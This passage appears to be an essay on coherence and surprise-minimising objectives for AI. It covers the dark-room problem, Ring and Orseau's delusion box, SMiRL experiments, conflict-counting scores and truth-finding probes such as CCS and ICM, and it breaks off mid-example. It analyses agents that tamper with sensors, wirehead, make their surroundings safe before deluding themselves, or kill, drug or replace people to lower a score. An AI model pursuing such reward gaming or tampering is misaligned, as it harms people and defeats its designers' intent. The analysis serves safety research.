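F = D(q(s) ‖ p(s)) − average of ln p(o | s) under q

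Here q(s) is what the agent currently believes about the hidden state s, p(s) is what it expected beforehand, and p(s | o) is what it would believe after updating perfectly on o. D is relative entropy, the same measure Richardson uses. The first form shows that free energy is never lower than surprise, because D is never negative. The second form contains only quantities the agent has.

Suppose the robot thinks today is equally likely to be busy or slow, and expects customers in 80% of minutes on a busy day and 20% on a slow one. Then a customer comes in. The robot had given this a 50% chance, so its surprise is 0.69. If it doesn't update its view of the day, its free energy is 0.92. If it updates to the correct 80% chance that the day is busy, its free energy falls to 0.69. No other belief about the day can lower it further, but the robot can still lower its future free energy by acting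 so that it observes things it finds more likely.

One objection to this is that a creature that minimized surprise should find a dark, silent room and stay there, since nothing in it would be surprising, but animals don't do this. Friston, Thornton and Clark (2012) debate the objection in *Free-Energy Minimization and the Dark-Room Problem*, written as a conversation between a physicist, an information theorist and a philosopher. Friston, the physicist, replies that the objection confuses two quantities. One is H(s), the average unpredictability of the sensations themselves, which is low in a dark room. The other is H(s | m), their average surprise for a creature with model m, where the model includes the creature's body and everything evolution has led it to expect. A creature that expects food, light and movement finds a dark room very surprising and leaves, though some cave animals stay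 because they expect darkness.

The reply works for the robot if we fix its expectation of customers at 90%. Every minute in the storeroom then carries a penalty of 2.30, compared with 1.20 in the workshop, so the robot goes back to work. But this result depends on our choice of 90%. If we fixed the expectation at 0% instead, the same robot would stay in the storeroom for good.

The information theorist Thornton illustrates this point with four imaginary camera robots at a football stadium. All four minimize surprise, but each assigns probabilities differently. When a patch of pink appears in the picture, one robot crashes into a barrier while trying to sharpen the patch's edge. Another does nothing. A third wanders off and films a tartan flag in a back room, and the fourth recognizes a pink elephant on the pitch and flees. Thornton concludes that "reduce surprise" fits almost any behaviour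 until someone specifies where the probabilities come from.

Friston answers that for any given environment one model has the lowest average free energy, and that evolution or a robot's designer would select that model. This is plausible for animals, since an animal that stays in an empty room starves. It is much less reassuring for machines, because a robot plugged into a socket in a storeroom can stay there indefinitely, and a designer who selected robots only for low surprise would choose that one.

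### Are the goals already in the model?

Sun and Firestone revived the objection in *The Dark Room Problem* (2020), which prompted two published replies. The paper first rejects the answer that hunger would drive a person out of the room. Hunger in an empty room is easy to predict because it just gets worse, so an agent whose only goal is accurate prediction has no reason to prevent it.

Friston's answer is that people predict they won't stay in dark rooms. Sun and Firestone object that this could explain any other behavior as well as it explains leaving the room. By the same reasoning, people dance because they predict they won't stand still, and give to charity because they predict they will do good deeds. Sun and Firestone compare Friston's answer with B. F. Skinner's claim that people talk to themselves because they find it reinforcing. Noam Chomsky had objected that such explanations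 are either false or so flexible that they explain nothing.

They also point out that a thirsty agent that predicts it will drink can remove the mismatch by drinking or by dropping the prediction. Dropping the prediction may well be easier. Making it impossible to revise would rule out that option, but people on a hunger strike or a religious fast do seem to revise such predictions.

Van de Cruys, Friston and Clark argue in *Controlled Optimism* that agents hold their predictions with different degrees of confidence, which they call precision. An agent changes the world to match a very precise prediction, which therefore works like a goal, but revises a less precise one in response to evidence, as it would an ordinary belief. Some precise predictions are innate, such as the expectation of adequate blood sugar, and others come from habit or from other people. A hunger striker temporarily gives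 social expectations more precision than bodily ones. A child who sees herself as brilliant at maths and then does badly may lower her expectation, which turns a goal back into a belief.

Van de Cruys and colleagues call the predictions that act as goals "optimistic". Sun and Firestone, in *Optimism and Pessimism in the Predictive Brain*, object that a prediction is optimistic only relative to what someone wants. A feast with friends is an optimistic prediction for most people, but not for an ascetic who prefers to meditate alone. They also imagine a "Homeostatic Room" where a drip and a thermostat meet every bodily expectation, and doubt that anyone would stay. People also often try to prevent what they predict. Someone who expects to drink too much tonight may take less cash or ask friends to keep watch, whereas an agent that always made its predictions come true would drink more.

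The second reply, from Seth, Millidge and colleagues in *Curious Inferences*, is that an agent that minimizes surprise over a long period has to learn about its surroundings, even if learning raises its surprise for a while. They formalize this as expected free energy, the free energy the agent expects from a sequence of actions. One part of the formula rewards actions in proportion to how much the agent expects them to change its beliefs. An agent in a dark room learns nothing, so it has a reason to go out and look around.

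Suppose a noticeboard in the corridor lists every customer's appointment. Reading it would let the robot predict each arrival exactly, reducing its surprise in the workshop from 0.69 to 0. A robot that valued information would leave the storeroom to read it. It could then predict both rooms perfectly, so curiosity would give it no reason to choose the workshop over the storeroom. Sun and Firestone complain that Seth and colleagues don't say how long the long run is, and that people do many things with no predictive benefit, such as replaying a favourite song or, when terminally ill, taking a trip they always dreamed of. Seth and colleagues concede that their approach may not explain poetry or rollercoasters in detail, but they regard free energy as a framework that can generate testable models but can't itself be proved or disproved.

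Klein (2020), in *Predictive Processing*, sides with Sun and Firestone and adds that an agent that learns only how wrong its last guess was may need many guesses to find the right answer, which is too slow when it faces an immediate danger such as a lion.

Whichever theory of the brain turns out to be best, the exchange shows that a designer would have to supply a machine's preferences, as evolution did for animals. Van de Cruys and colleagues say that behaviour follows from minimizing long-term prediction error once we specify an organism, its niche and its initial expectations about the states it should be in. Those expectations already contain the goals. *Free-energy minimization in joint agent-environment systems* (2018) shows the same dependence in a mathematical model. Free energy is lowest when the agent's beliefs fit its environment and, if it has built-in preferences, when it also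 gets the observations it prefers. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes agents of this kind as planning backward from preferred outcomes.

### The delusion box

Fixing the robot's expectation at 90% gets it out of the storeroom but also gives it a reason to tamper with the sensor. Instead of waiting for customers, it could hang a coat from a fan so that the sensor registers an arrival every minute, which would cut its average surprise from 1.20 to 0.11.

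Ring and Orseau (2011), in *Delusion, Survival, and Intelligent Agents*, study this kind of tampering in general. They imagine a "delusion box" that sits between an agent and its surroundings and runs whatever program the agent gives it. At first the box passes the agent's observations through unchanged, but the agent can program it to replace them with anything.

Ring and Orseau compare four versions of AIXI, a theoretical agent that no real computer could run. AIXI considers every computable environment consistent with its experience and picks the action with the highest expected utility. The four versions differ in what gives them utility.

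| Agent | What gives it utility | What it does with the box |
|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement-learning | A reward signal that forms part of each observation | Sets the signal to its maximum |
| Goal-seeking | Observations that meet a goal, preferably soon | Produces the shortest series of observations that meets the goal |
| Prediction-seeking | Each correct prediction of its next observation | Produces a series that is easy to predict |
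| Knowledge-seeking | Ruling out possible environments | Does not use it consistently |

The reinforcement-learning agent may use the box without being sure that it exists. Let P be the probability it gives to the box's existence and r̄ the average reward, between 0 and 1, that it expects without using the box. If it uses the box, it expects at least P. If it doesn't, it expects at most 1 − P(1 − r̄), even if a world without a box would give it full reward. Using the box therefore has the higher expected reward whenever P exceeds 1/(2 − r̄). For example, an agent that expects an average reward of 0.5 uses the box if it is more than two-thirds sure that the box exists.

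The goal-seeking agent may need to be much less confident that the box exists before using it. Its utility halves with every step it takes to reach the goal. If reaching the goal takes ten steps by real work, and faking the necessary observations with the box would take three, the agent uses the box once it thinks there is more than a 1 in 128 chance that the box exists.

The prediction-seeking agent is the closest of the four to a coherence maximizer, since its goal is for its predictions to match its observations. In a complex world, it makes many mistakes before it learns to predict well. Once it concludes that it probably has a box, it can program the box to show it a simple sequence and stop making mistakes. It loses more information this way than the reinforcement-learning agent does, because it has to replace all its observations and can no longer see the world, whereas the reinforcement-learning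 agent can change its reward signal and still observe everything else.

The knowledge-seeking agent wants observations that rule out as many of its hypotheses as possible. It wrote the box's program, so it already knows what the box will output. That output fits every environment that contains a box, so it can't help the agent tell them apart. To learn which environment it is in, the agent has to let real observations through.

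This makes the knowledge-seeker more honest, but not necessarily useful. Ring and Orseau describe it as in many ways the opposite of the prediction-seeker because it learns most when its expectations fail, so it has a motive to investigate whatever it can't predict, whether or not the answer matters to anyone. Their paper offers "statements" and "arguments" instead of formal theorems. For this agent, they argue only about a version that already knows its environment, and they expect the learning version to behave similarly.

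Ring and Orseau then let the environment overwrite the agent's program, so that the agent can in effect die. The prediction-seeker must now observe the world to avoid danger, but observing the world leads to errors. They suggest that it may still find the box appealing. The goal-seeker, they write, could first make its surroundings safe by eliminating threats, negotiating or hiding, and then use the box undisturbed.

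One remedy is to define utility over the agent's model of the world instead of over its observations. Hibbard's *Wireheading, the Delusion Box and Model-Based Utility Functions* defends this approach but notes that it requires an accurate model, since someone who mistakes a pistol for a hair dryer may shoot themselves while drying their hair. A robot with such a utility function would know that the coat on the fan is not a customer. But the remedy doesn't stop an agent from changing the world itself. If the robot's goal were accurate beliefs about how many customers come in, it could still lock the door. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) extends the point to any agent that maximizes an internal reward, whose "dark room" is whichever state gives it the most reward. Its example is a laundry robot rewarded for cleaning dirty clothes, which could get more reward by dirtying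 clean ones.

### Experiments with surprise-minimizing agents

Some agents built to minimize surprise behave better than one might expect. *SMiRL* (Berseth, Geng and colleagues, 2019) reports the best-known early experiments. As the agent plays, it keeps a statistical model of the states it has seen in the current episode. Its reward for entering a state s is log p(s), the logarithm of the probability that this model gives to s, so it earns a higher reward for familiar states than for strange ones and nothing extra for playing well.

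| Environment | Source of disruption | What the agent learned |
|---|---|---|
| Tetris | Falling pieces fill the board | To clear rows, with no deaths after 3,000 rounds of training |
| Two levels of the game Doom | Enemies throw fireballs | To dodge them |
| Simulated humanoid by a cliff | It starts out sliding toward the edge | To brace itself against the ground |
| Humanoid on a treadmill | The platform moves backward | To jump forward |
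| Humanoid on a pedestal | Random forces and thrown objects | To keep its balance |
| Haunted house | Enemies chase the agent | To search for doors leading to a safe room, with a bonus for exploring |

Agents that Berseth and colleagues rewarded for novelty did badly in the same settings. In Tetris, they built ever more varied piles of blocks instead of clearing them, and the humanoids jumped off the cliff and the pedestal. The haunted house also supports part of Seth and colleagues' argument. The doors move between episodes, so looking for them raises the agent's surprise at first, but the trained agent still looks for them because finding them leads to much lower surprise later. However, the agent reached the safe room only when Berseth and colleagues added the exploration bonus to surprise minimization.

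The results depend heavily on the choice of environment. In Tetris, the agent can't retreat anywhere quiet, because the pieces keep falling whatever it does. The haunted house has a quiet room, but a sensible player would want to be there anyway. Berseth and colleagues chose environments that become disordered on their own, and they warn that in static ones their agent may find trivial ways to keep surprise low.

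Berseth and colleagues also measured how much environments differ in this respect by comparing how varied the states became under a surprise-minimizer, a novelty-seeker and an agent acting at random. On their combined scale, a negative score means that disorder arises without the agent's help. Tetris scored −10.4 and the two Doom levels −8.5 and −43.4. Among older Atari games, Space Invaders scored −8.3 but Berzerk +14.3. The researchers expected their method to do poorly on most Atari games.

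Another of their experiments bears on where goals come from. Before a game of Tetris began, they filled the agent's memory with pictures of a checkerboard pattern on the board. The agent then arranged the falling pieces to resemble that pattern. The experimenters kept the same reward formula and changed only which states counted as familiar, a role the free-energy reply gives to evolution.

More recent work treats the retreat into inactivity as a known defect. *Principled Direction-Free Intrinsic Motivation through Model-Free Epistemic Free-Energy Estimators* (2026) illustrates it with two small grid worlds. In one, the agent has to catch butterflies that move at random. Minimizing surprise suits this task, while an agent that seeks out prediction errors chases the random motion. In the other, the agent has to find the exit of an unchanging maze. An agent that minimizes surprise stands still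 there, since it sees nothing new as long as it doesn't move. The paper aims for a single objective that works in both worlds without an operator choosing whether the agent should seek or avoid surprise.

An earlier proposal, *Surprise-Adaptive Intrinsic Motivation for Unsupervised Reinforcement Learning* (2024), lets the agent switch between minimizing and maximizing surprise according to how much it can control the disorder around it. This is a sensible way to keep an agent from standing still in a maze, but an agent shouldn't always use the control it has. For example, the repair robot has a lot of control over how unpredictable its customers are because it can lock them out.

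### Beliefs that make other beliefs true

An agent can sometimes change the facts that decide its score just by adopting a belief. The philosopher Hilary Greaves described several such cases in 2013.

In one of them, Emily walks through a garden and sees a child playing on the grass. Ten more children are in a summerhouse, and they can read her mind. If she is certain that there is no child on the grass, all ten will come out to play. If she is certain that there is one, each of the ten will have a one-half chance of coming out. Emily wants the lowest total Brier penalty for her beliefs about all eleven children.

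If she believes what she sees, she has no penalty for the child on the grass. Her best credence for each of the ten children in the summerhouse is then 0.5, which adds a penalty of 0.25 per child, or 2.5 in total. If she instead becomes certain that the grass is empty, she has a penalty of 1 for that belief, but she then knows that all ten children will come out, so she can be certain of that with no further penalty. Denying what she sees therefore lowers her total penalty from 2.5 to 1. It lowers the total whenever there are more than four children in the summerhouse.

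In another of Greaves's cases, Bob is about to jump across a chasm, and his chance of success equals his confidence that he will succeed. Whether he is certain of success or certain of failure, he will be right, so accuracy gives him no reason to prefer the belief that gets him across.

Philosophers disagree about whether Emily should take what some call an epistemic bribe. Those who judge beliefs by their consequences may accept it, but many people find it absurd for her to deny that she can see a child. One response is to compare sets of beliefs while holding the facts fixed, on the grounds that beliefs should fit the world and not the other way round. However many children come out, Emily's penalty is one point lower if she believes in the child she can see and her other beliefs stay the same. This rule gives the sensible verdict, but it is another external constraint. Ordinary reinforcement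 learning doesn't impose it. The agent's reward depends on what happens after it acts, so an agent rewarded for its total accuracy would learn to take the bribe.

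## Could conflict between agents be resolved by removing agents?

An agent that can change the facts behind its score may also be able to change which people exist and what they want. This matters if a designer asks it to make the world coherent, not just its own beliefs, because a score for the world has to depend on something about the people in it. The simplest measure is the number of pairs of people whose beliefs or aims conflict.

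### Counting conflicts in a population

If five neighbours share a walnut tree, and three want to cut it down while two want to keep it, there are 3 × 2 = 6 conflicting pairs, because each of the three conflicts with each of the two. The count would be the same if they disagreed about a fact, with three believing the tree is diseased and two believing it is healthy.

An agent that wants only to lower this number can bring it to zero by persuading the two with a tree surgeon's report, altering their desires with a drug, killing them, or killing everyone. This is a thought experiment about a scoring rule, not a description of anything an AI system has done. In any population, removing people never creates a conflict among those who remain, so it never raises the count. A world with nobody in it always scores zero, as the empty belief base did on inconsistency measures.

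The score never favors persuasion over killing, and it can favor killing when persuasion might fail. If the tree surgeon's report has an 80% chance of convincing both people and otherwise convinces neither, the agent expects 0.2 × 6 = 1.2 conflicting pairs to remain, whereas killing both is certain to leave none. Survivors can also disagree later on a new yes-or-no question, where five people can form up to six conflicting pairs, three people up to two, and one person none.

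A designer might divide the number of conflicts by the number of people, or count satisfied aims instead. In the table, the neighbours cut down the tree whenever anyone is left to do it, and only the aims of living people count.

| What the agent does | Conflicting pairs | Pairs per person | Satisfied aims | Frustrated aims |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 6 | 1.2 | 3 | 2 |
| Persuades the two, or alters their desires | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
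| Removes the two | 0 | 0 | 3 | 0 |
| Removes everyone | 0 | Undefined | 0 | 0 |
| Replaces the two with two people who want the tree felled | 0 | 0 | 5 | 0 |
| Adds ten people who want the tree felled | 26 | 1.73 | 13 | 2 |

Averaging rules out the empty world only because the average is undefined when there are no people. Removing the two, or everyone but one person, still gives a perfect score. The agent can also lower the average by adding people who don't care about the tree. Adding 56 of them brings it below 0.1, although the original six pairs still disagree.

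Scoring by the number of satisfied aims changes the results more. Removing the two no longer raises the score, and removing everyone becomes the worst option. But replacing the two scores as well as persuading them, and creating people who already want what is going to happen scores better than either, with no limit on how high the score can go. If the designer instead uses the share of aims that are satisfied, killing the two again improves the score, raising it from 60% to 100%.

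### The benevolent world-exploder

Philosophers know this problem from a debate about suffering. Karl Popper had suggested that ethics should demand the least avoidable suffering for all instead of the greatest happiness. R. N. Smart (1958) replied in *Negative Utilitarianism* by imagining a ruler with a weapon that can destroy the human race instantly and painlessly. Some people will certainly suffer if humanity lives on, so using the weapon would reduce suffering. A ruler guided only by Popper's principle would therefore have a duty to use it, which Smart thought plainly wicked.

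Popper had two further principles, which Smart summarizes as "Tolerate the tolerant" and "No tyranny", and a world-exploder might seem to break both. Smart answers that we can justify these principles by their consequences, since even benevolent tyranny leads to misery in the long run. That justification would no longer apply after the explosion, because there would be no long run. If the principles are instead independent and conflict with the duty to reduce suffering, he thinks someone who takes that duty seriously should override them.

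The same reasoning applies to the conflict score. Killing the two neighbours would provoke fear, revenge and further disputes, which gives the agent a good reason to spare them. But this doesn't protect against killing all five people at once, because no one would be left to react.

Defenders of negative utilitarianism, the view that we should only minimize suffering, have answered Smart in several ways. Knutsson (2019), in *The world destruction argument*, argues that traditional utilitarianism, which subtracts suffering from happiness, is at least as vulnerable. Under traditional utilitarianism, it would be right to kill everyone, even in a paradise without suffering, and replace them with beings whose total well-being was slightly greater. Unlike negative utilitarianism, it could also permit a replacement that increased suffering, as long as happiness increased more.

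Knutsson's comparison is a fair reply to anyone who rejects negative utilitarianism in favour of the traditional kind. It doesn't help the designer, because it shows that scoring satisfied aims instead of conflicts exchanges one degenerate solution for another, in which the neighbours are replaced rather than removed.

Knutsson also considers utilitarian replies to smaller cases, such as a doctor who could kill one patient and use her organs to save five others. One reply is that killing is unlikely to be the best act in real life. Another is that people should follow ordinary moral rules instead of calculating the consequences of every act. Both are sensible advice for people, who often miscalculate and could rarely kill without being caught or stopped. These replies would protect the neighbours less from a machine that could predict the outcome well and act without resistance.

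A different reply separates what makes a world better from what anyone may do to improve it. *Minimalist Axiologies* (Center for Reducing Suffering, 2024) lists reasons from virtue ethics, deontology, social contract theory and care ethics for rejecting killing to prevent suffering. Someone who accepts one of these theories can consistently believe that an empty world contains no suffering and that killing is still wrong. A maximizer has no such separate prohibition on killing unless its designer adds one as a constraint. Häyry's *Exit Duty Generator* (2023) instead revises the theory of value, basing negative utilitarianism on needs rather than pleasure and pain to avoid a duty to end all sentient life.

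### Frustrated and missing preferences

The conflict score is even closer to antifrustrationism, a theory about preferences that Fehige (1998) defends in *A Pareto Principle for Possible People*. It holds that a satisfied preference and no preference are equally good, other things being equal, and that a frustrated preference is worse than either. *Minimalist views of wellbeing* (2023) quotes Fehige as writing that we "don't do any good by creating satisfied extra preferences". Peter Singer once compared creating an unsatisfied preference to entering a debit in a moral ledger, where satisfying the preference only cancels the debit.

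This explains the last column of the table. The best possible number of frustrated aims is zero, and an empty world achieves it. Adding ten contented people brings no benefit, so antifrustrationism avoids the incentive to create people who want whatever happens. But it also ranks a world of a billion people whose lives go exactly as they want, except for one unfulfilled wish each, below a world with nobody in it. Center on Long-Term Risk's *Antifrustrationism* lists Gustaf Arrhenius, Nils Holtug and Jesper Ryberg among the philosophers who have criticized the theory.

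Antifrustrationism doesn't treat killing as harmless, however. The table includes only the aims of the living, but Fehige holds that preferences can matter even when people are unaware of them, which allows for the view that death frustrates a wish to live. Suppose the two neighbours want to live as well as to keep the tree. If the agent leaves them alone and the others fell the tree, two wishes go unmet, whereas killing them leaves four unmet because it also frustrates each neighbour's wish to live.

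Counting frustrated wishes is better than scoring conflict, but the result depends on how the agent weighs the wishes that people would have had later. If each of the two people would go on to form two more wishes that nobody fulfilled, sparing them would lead to six frustrated wishes and killing them to only four. A designer could keep the agent from favoring killing by giving the wish to live enough weight, but that weight comes from a view about the importance of life.

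Johann Frick's account avoids some of this arithmetic. According to *Minimalist views of wellbeing*, he holds that what matters is how well people fare if they exist, and rejects the idea that we should produce as much well-being as possible, whether in existing people or in new ones. On this view, there is no reason to create satisfied people just to increase satisfaction, and nothing to gain from replacing the two neighbours with people who are easier to please.

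### Changing what people want

The agent could leave everyone alive and make the two neighbours stop wanting the tree. Theories that judge a world by the preferences in it have difficulty with actions that change those preferences. *Preferences* (Fehige and Wessels, 1998) includes a symposium on this problem that covers choices affecting which preferences will exist.

In the same collection, Elijah Millgram argues that people can't normally acquire a desire just by deciding to have it. But their desires do adjust to what they can get. Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) takes its title from the fable of the fox who can't reach some grapes and concludes that they are sour. Elster used the term "adaptive preferences" for preferences that people form in this way without intending to. He asked why a theory of welfare should count a want as satisfied if the person has it only because nothing else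 was available. Amartya Sen raised a related worry about people in lasting poverty, who may learn to desire so little that their satisfaction hides how badly off they are.

An agent that controls the options can exploit this process. It could fence off the tree, let its branches die back and wait for the two neighbours to decide that they never liked it much. The conflict score would fall to zero without the agent drugging anyone.

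In a 2009 paper, Donald Bruckner argued that adaptive preferences can be worth pursuing if the person would endorse them on reflection. Someone who loses the use of her legs and comes to love swimming has adapted to her circumstances, but it would be insulting to dismiss her new preference as a mistake. This seems right, so the designer can't simply forbid the agent to count preferences that people formed under constraint. Whether a preference should count depends on how it arose and whether the person would keep it if she understood that.

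Richard Brandt offers one test in *Preferences*. A preference fails if vividly picturing well-supported facts would change it, for example because it came from a false belief or a teacher's suggestion. A preference based on the tree surgeon's report would pass if the report was accurate, and one based on the staged decline of the tree probably wouldn't. The test doesn't depend on the number of conflicts, so it would reject a manufactured agreement even if everyone in the courtyard were now content.

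### Merging beliefs without changing anyone's mind

Logicians have a way to form a consistent view from people who disagree. It is called belief merging, and Sébastien Konieczny and Ramón Pino Pérez published the standard postulates in 2002. A merging operator takes a list of belief bases, one for each agent, together with a constraint that the answer must satisfy, and gives a single view for the group. Its main conditions are these:

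- The result satisfies the constraint, and is consistent if the constraint is.
- If the agents' beliefs are all compatible with one another and with the constraint, the result keeps all of them.
- When two agents' beliefs both satisfy the constraint, the result can't be compatible with one agent's beliefs and incompatible with the other's.
- If two groups reach compatible results separately, merging them together gives what the two results jointly imply.

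The remaining postulates deal with rewording and with changes to the constraint.

One common merging method chooses the possible worlds with the smallest total distance from the agents' beliefs. If three neighbours believe the tree is diseased and two believe it is healthy, a world with a diseased tree is at distance 1 from the beliefs of each of the two, for a total of 2. A world with a healthy tree has a total of 3. The group can therefore act as if the tree is diseased, but the two neighbours still believe it is healthy, so all six conflicting pairs remain.

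This works because the list of agents is an input. The postulates state how the result should depend on the list, but they don't rank one list above another, so they give no basis for preferring three agents to five. An agent that was scored on total distance and could choose the list would improve its score from 2 to 0 by deleting the two dissenters. It could also change the group's verdict by adding two agents who believed that the tree was healthy. The totals would then be 4 and 3, and the verdict would have changed without anyone learning anything about the tree.

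The third condition adds a value, because it requires impartiality between two agents who disagree. Consistency alone would allow the operator to adopt one neighbour's beliefs and ignore the other's.

### When one person changes her mind

Revision can change individual agents' beliefs, whereas merging leaves them alone. *A Study of Belief Revision Postulates in Multi-Agent Systems* (Thielscher and Son, 2026) extends the AGM postulates to cases where one agent comes to believe something and a planner needs to work out what everyone believes afterwards. It represents all the agents' beliefs in a Kripke model, a diagram whose points are possible worlds and whose links show which worlds each agent considers possible. Further links from those worlds show what each agent believes about the other agents' beliefs.

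Most of the generalized postulates closely match the originals. A new one requires that when one agent comes to believe something consistent, every agent whose beliefs were consistent still has consistent beliefs afterward.

Thielscher and Son then define a generalized full-meet operator. When the new belief is compatible with the agent's old ones, she adds it and the others keep their ordinary beliefs about the world. When it isn't, the operator replaces the whole diagram with one in which every agent believes only tautologies, then adds the new belief for that agent alone.

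Suppose Anna believes that the tree is diseased and then comes to believe that it is healthy. After this revision, her neighbour Ben no longer has any view about the tree, the weather or his own address. He also gains the false belief that Anna doesn't think the tree is healthy, because in the blank diagram everyone believes that everyone else is ignorant.

Thielscher and Son prove that this operator satisfies all their generalized AGM postulates, and they use it to show that the postulates are compatible. Unlike Smart's ruler, this result is a theorem, but it concerns a formal model and doesn't show that anyone could erase another person's memory. They call the operator "very drastic" and too strong for practical purposes, and they develop a more refined one. For a designer, the result means that the generalized postulates don't protect bystanders, because none of them requires Ben to keep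 his beliefs when Anna's new belief contradicts her old ones.

The model also starts from a finite, non-empty set of agents, and revision never changes that set. The model therefore can't represent killing Ben, though it can represent him with an empty mind, which is enough to remove every disagreement he had about the tree.

### Can restrictions rule these solutions out?

A designer could add rules about what the agent may do to people. By Smart's argument, if the rules are justified by the conflict score, they won't hold in the cases where breaking them lowers the score most, so they have to take priority over the score.

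The designer could fix the population by letting the agent compare only outcomes in which the same five people exist. This rules out removal, replacement and the creation of agreeable newcomers, but the agent can still drug the two neighbours. The restriction assumes that people's continued existence has value, or at least that the agent has no authority to decide who lives. Frick's view would support the ban on creating newcomers.

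The designer might therefore fix people's aims as well, by scoring the agent on what the five want today. Then the count is six whatever the agent does, so the score no longer guides it. To make progress, the agent would have to find out why people want what they do. If the three want more light in their flats and the two want shade for a bench, pruning the tree might satisfy everyone. Looking for that solution makes sense only if it matters that people get what they want, which is a different goal from eliminating conflict.

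**No interference with beliefs.** The designer could add a postulate to the multi-agent model that a change in Anna's beliefs leaves Ben's beliefs about the world unchanged. As a rule for conduct, a ban on influencing anyone's beliefs is too broad, because it would stop the agent from showing people the tree surgeon's report. It is also too narrow, because killing a neighbour doesn't count as influencing his beliefs. A more usable rule would permit honest evidence and forbid deception and drugs. That rule depends on respect for people's ability to reason for themselves, which a conflict score doesn't measure, since a lie that convinces both neighbours reduces conflict as much as the truth would.

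Requiring consent allows some forms of removal that seem acceptable. If two neighbours who share a courtyard are in conflict, one might happily move to a house with a garden if the other neighbours paid for it. Consent matters here because it respects people's authority over their own lives. The AI must get a person's consent before changing what she wants, because otherwise it could change her desires so that she agrees. She also has to know what she is agreeing to and be free to refuse. If everyone affected has to agree, each neighbour has a veto, and a designer who values consent has to accept that the conflict may continue indefinitely.

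The designer could count a conflict only if the people in it want it resolved. This would exclude many harmless conflicts, such as a chess game that two of the neighbours play every evening, each wanting to win. But it creates another degenerate solution, because the agent can persuade all five neighbours to stop minding the dispute about the tree. The score then falls to zero, even though three people still want to fell the tree and two still want to keep it. Killing all five would also reduce the score to zero, because dead people don't want anything resolved.

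The rules work better together. If the agent must keep the population fixed, present evidence honestly and get informed consent, it can't kill, replace or drug anyone, but it can still offer the tree surgeon's report or suggest pruning. If the two neighbours hear all of this and still want to keep the tree, the agent must leave all six conflicts in place.

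## Can a search for coherent labels find the true ones?

Researchers have also tried coherence maximization on a narrower task. They take a fixed list of statements and a pretrained language model, and search for the set of "true" and "false" labels that fits together best. The search can't delete a statement or remove anyone who disagrees, because it can't change the list or the model. It can still return the wrong labels, because many labellings of the list are equally consistent and only one is correct.

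### Contrast-Consistent Search

As a language model processes text, it computes long lists of numbers called activations. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced Contrast-Consistent Search (CCS), a method that tries to determine from these activations whether a statement is true, without using human labels.

The method turns each yes-or-no question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No", and records the activations for both. It subtracts the average "Yes" activations from one group and the average "No" activations from the other, so that the final word is no longer the most obvious difference. A probe, which is a simple formula with adjustable weights, then converts each statement's activations into a probability that the statement is true. If the two probabilities are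 p⁺ for "Yes" and p⁻ for "No", training adjusts the probe to minimize the average of

[p⁺ − (1 − p⁻)]² + min(p⁺, p⁻)²

The first part is the consistency term, which is zero when the two probabilities add up to 1. The second is the confidence term, which is zero when the probe assigns a probability of 0 to at least one of the answers.

| Probe's output for "Are cats mammals?" | p⁺ | p⁻ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Total |
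|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undecided | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Both answers false | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Yes | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No | 0 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

A probe could get a perfect score on the consistency term alone by answering 0.5 to everything, and on the confidence term alone by calling every statement false. Combining the two terms excludes both degenerate solutions.

They don't exclude the last row, because a probe that gets every answer wrong has the same loss as one that gets every answer right. Similarly, flipping every acceptance and rejection left Thagard and Verbeurgt's coherence score unchanged. Burns and colleagues dealt with this in their tests by reporting whichever direction was more accurate, which requires knowing the answers. They also suggested a solution that needs no labels. If the probe puts two statements in different groups, one of them must be false,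 so joining them with "and" produces a false statement. The group that contains this new statement is then the false one, provided the model handles "and" correctly.

Across ten datasets, CCS averaged 71.2% accuracy, compared with 67.2% for asking the models directly and 83.7% for a probe trained on correct labels. These averages cover five models and exclude a sixth, which had already been trained on most of the datasets.

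### Other patterns that fit

Burns and colleagues argued that few features of a model's activations other than truth would be consistent in this way. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar, Varma and colleagues, 2023) proves that a probe can reach zero loss by tracking any yes-or-no property of the questions. For example, a probe could output p⁺ = 1 and p⁻ = 0 for questions with an even number of letters, and the reverse for the rest. It would answer "Yes" to "Are cats mammals?" because the question has 14 letters.

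The proof shows only that such probes are possible. Training might never find one, and a simple probe might not be able to compute the property. Farquhar and colleagues therefore ran experiments to see which patterns CCS picks up in practice.

In one experiment, researchers added the word "Banana" to the end of a randomly chosen half of a set of film reviews and "Shed" to the rest. The probes were meant to classify each review as positive or negative. Their accuracy fell to 50%, no better than guessing, and many separated "Banana" from "Shed" perfectly. In a more realistic version, the researchers included in the prompt whether a character called Alice thought the review was positive, and the probes predicted her opinion instead of the review's sentiment.

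In a third experiment, the prompt showed Alice classifying texts correctly except when they were about companies, where she gave wrong answers because she disliked capitalism. It never stated her opinion on the text being classified. Almost half the CCS probes gave the wrong answers Alice would give about companies but did well on everything else. These probes differed from the others only in their random starting weights.

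Farquhar and colleagues also compared CCS with principal component analysis, a standard technique that finds the direction in which data vary most, without requiring consistency. The two methods agreed more often than independent methods of the same accuracy would. This suggests that CCS mostly finds whatever stands out in the activations, and that the consistency requirement adds little.

Farquhar and colleagues expect that requiring more kinds of consistency would exclude crude patterns like "Banana". They doubt that it would single out the truth, because a capable model can also represent what other people believe, and those beliefs may be consistent too. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024), in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs*, treat coherence as one of four requirements for counting a model's internal representation as a belief. The others are accuracy, uniformity and use, where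 "use" means that the representation affects what the model writes.

### Labels that predict one another

Wen and colleagues tried to get past these problems by adding a second kind of coherence. Their method, Internal Coherence Maximization (ICM), gives a labelled dataset D the score

U(D) = α × mutual predictability − inconsistencies

Mutual predictability measures how well a pretrained model can guess each label from all the others:

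mutual predictability = sum over i of log P(yᵢ | xᵢ, all the other labelled examples)

To calculate one term of this sum, the researchers prompt the model with every other example and its label, followed by example xᵢ, and record the probability it gives to the label yᵢ. The inconsistencies are pairs of labels that break a simple logical rule, and α sets the weight of predictability relative to them. Qiu and colleagues show that mutual predictability differs slightly from the probability of the whole set of labels, which is calculated by predicting each label only from those before it. They also show that the two roughly agree when there are many loosely related examples.

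Wen and colleagues illustrate the score with four statements:

1. Lying is more harmless than honesty.
2. Honesty is more harmless than lying.
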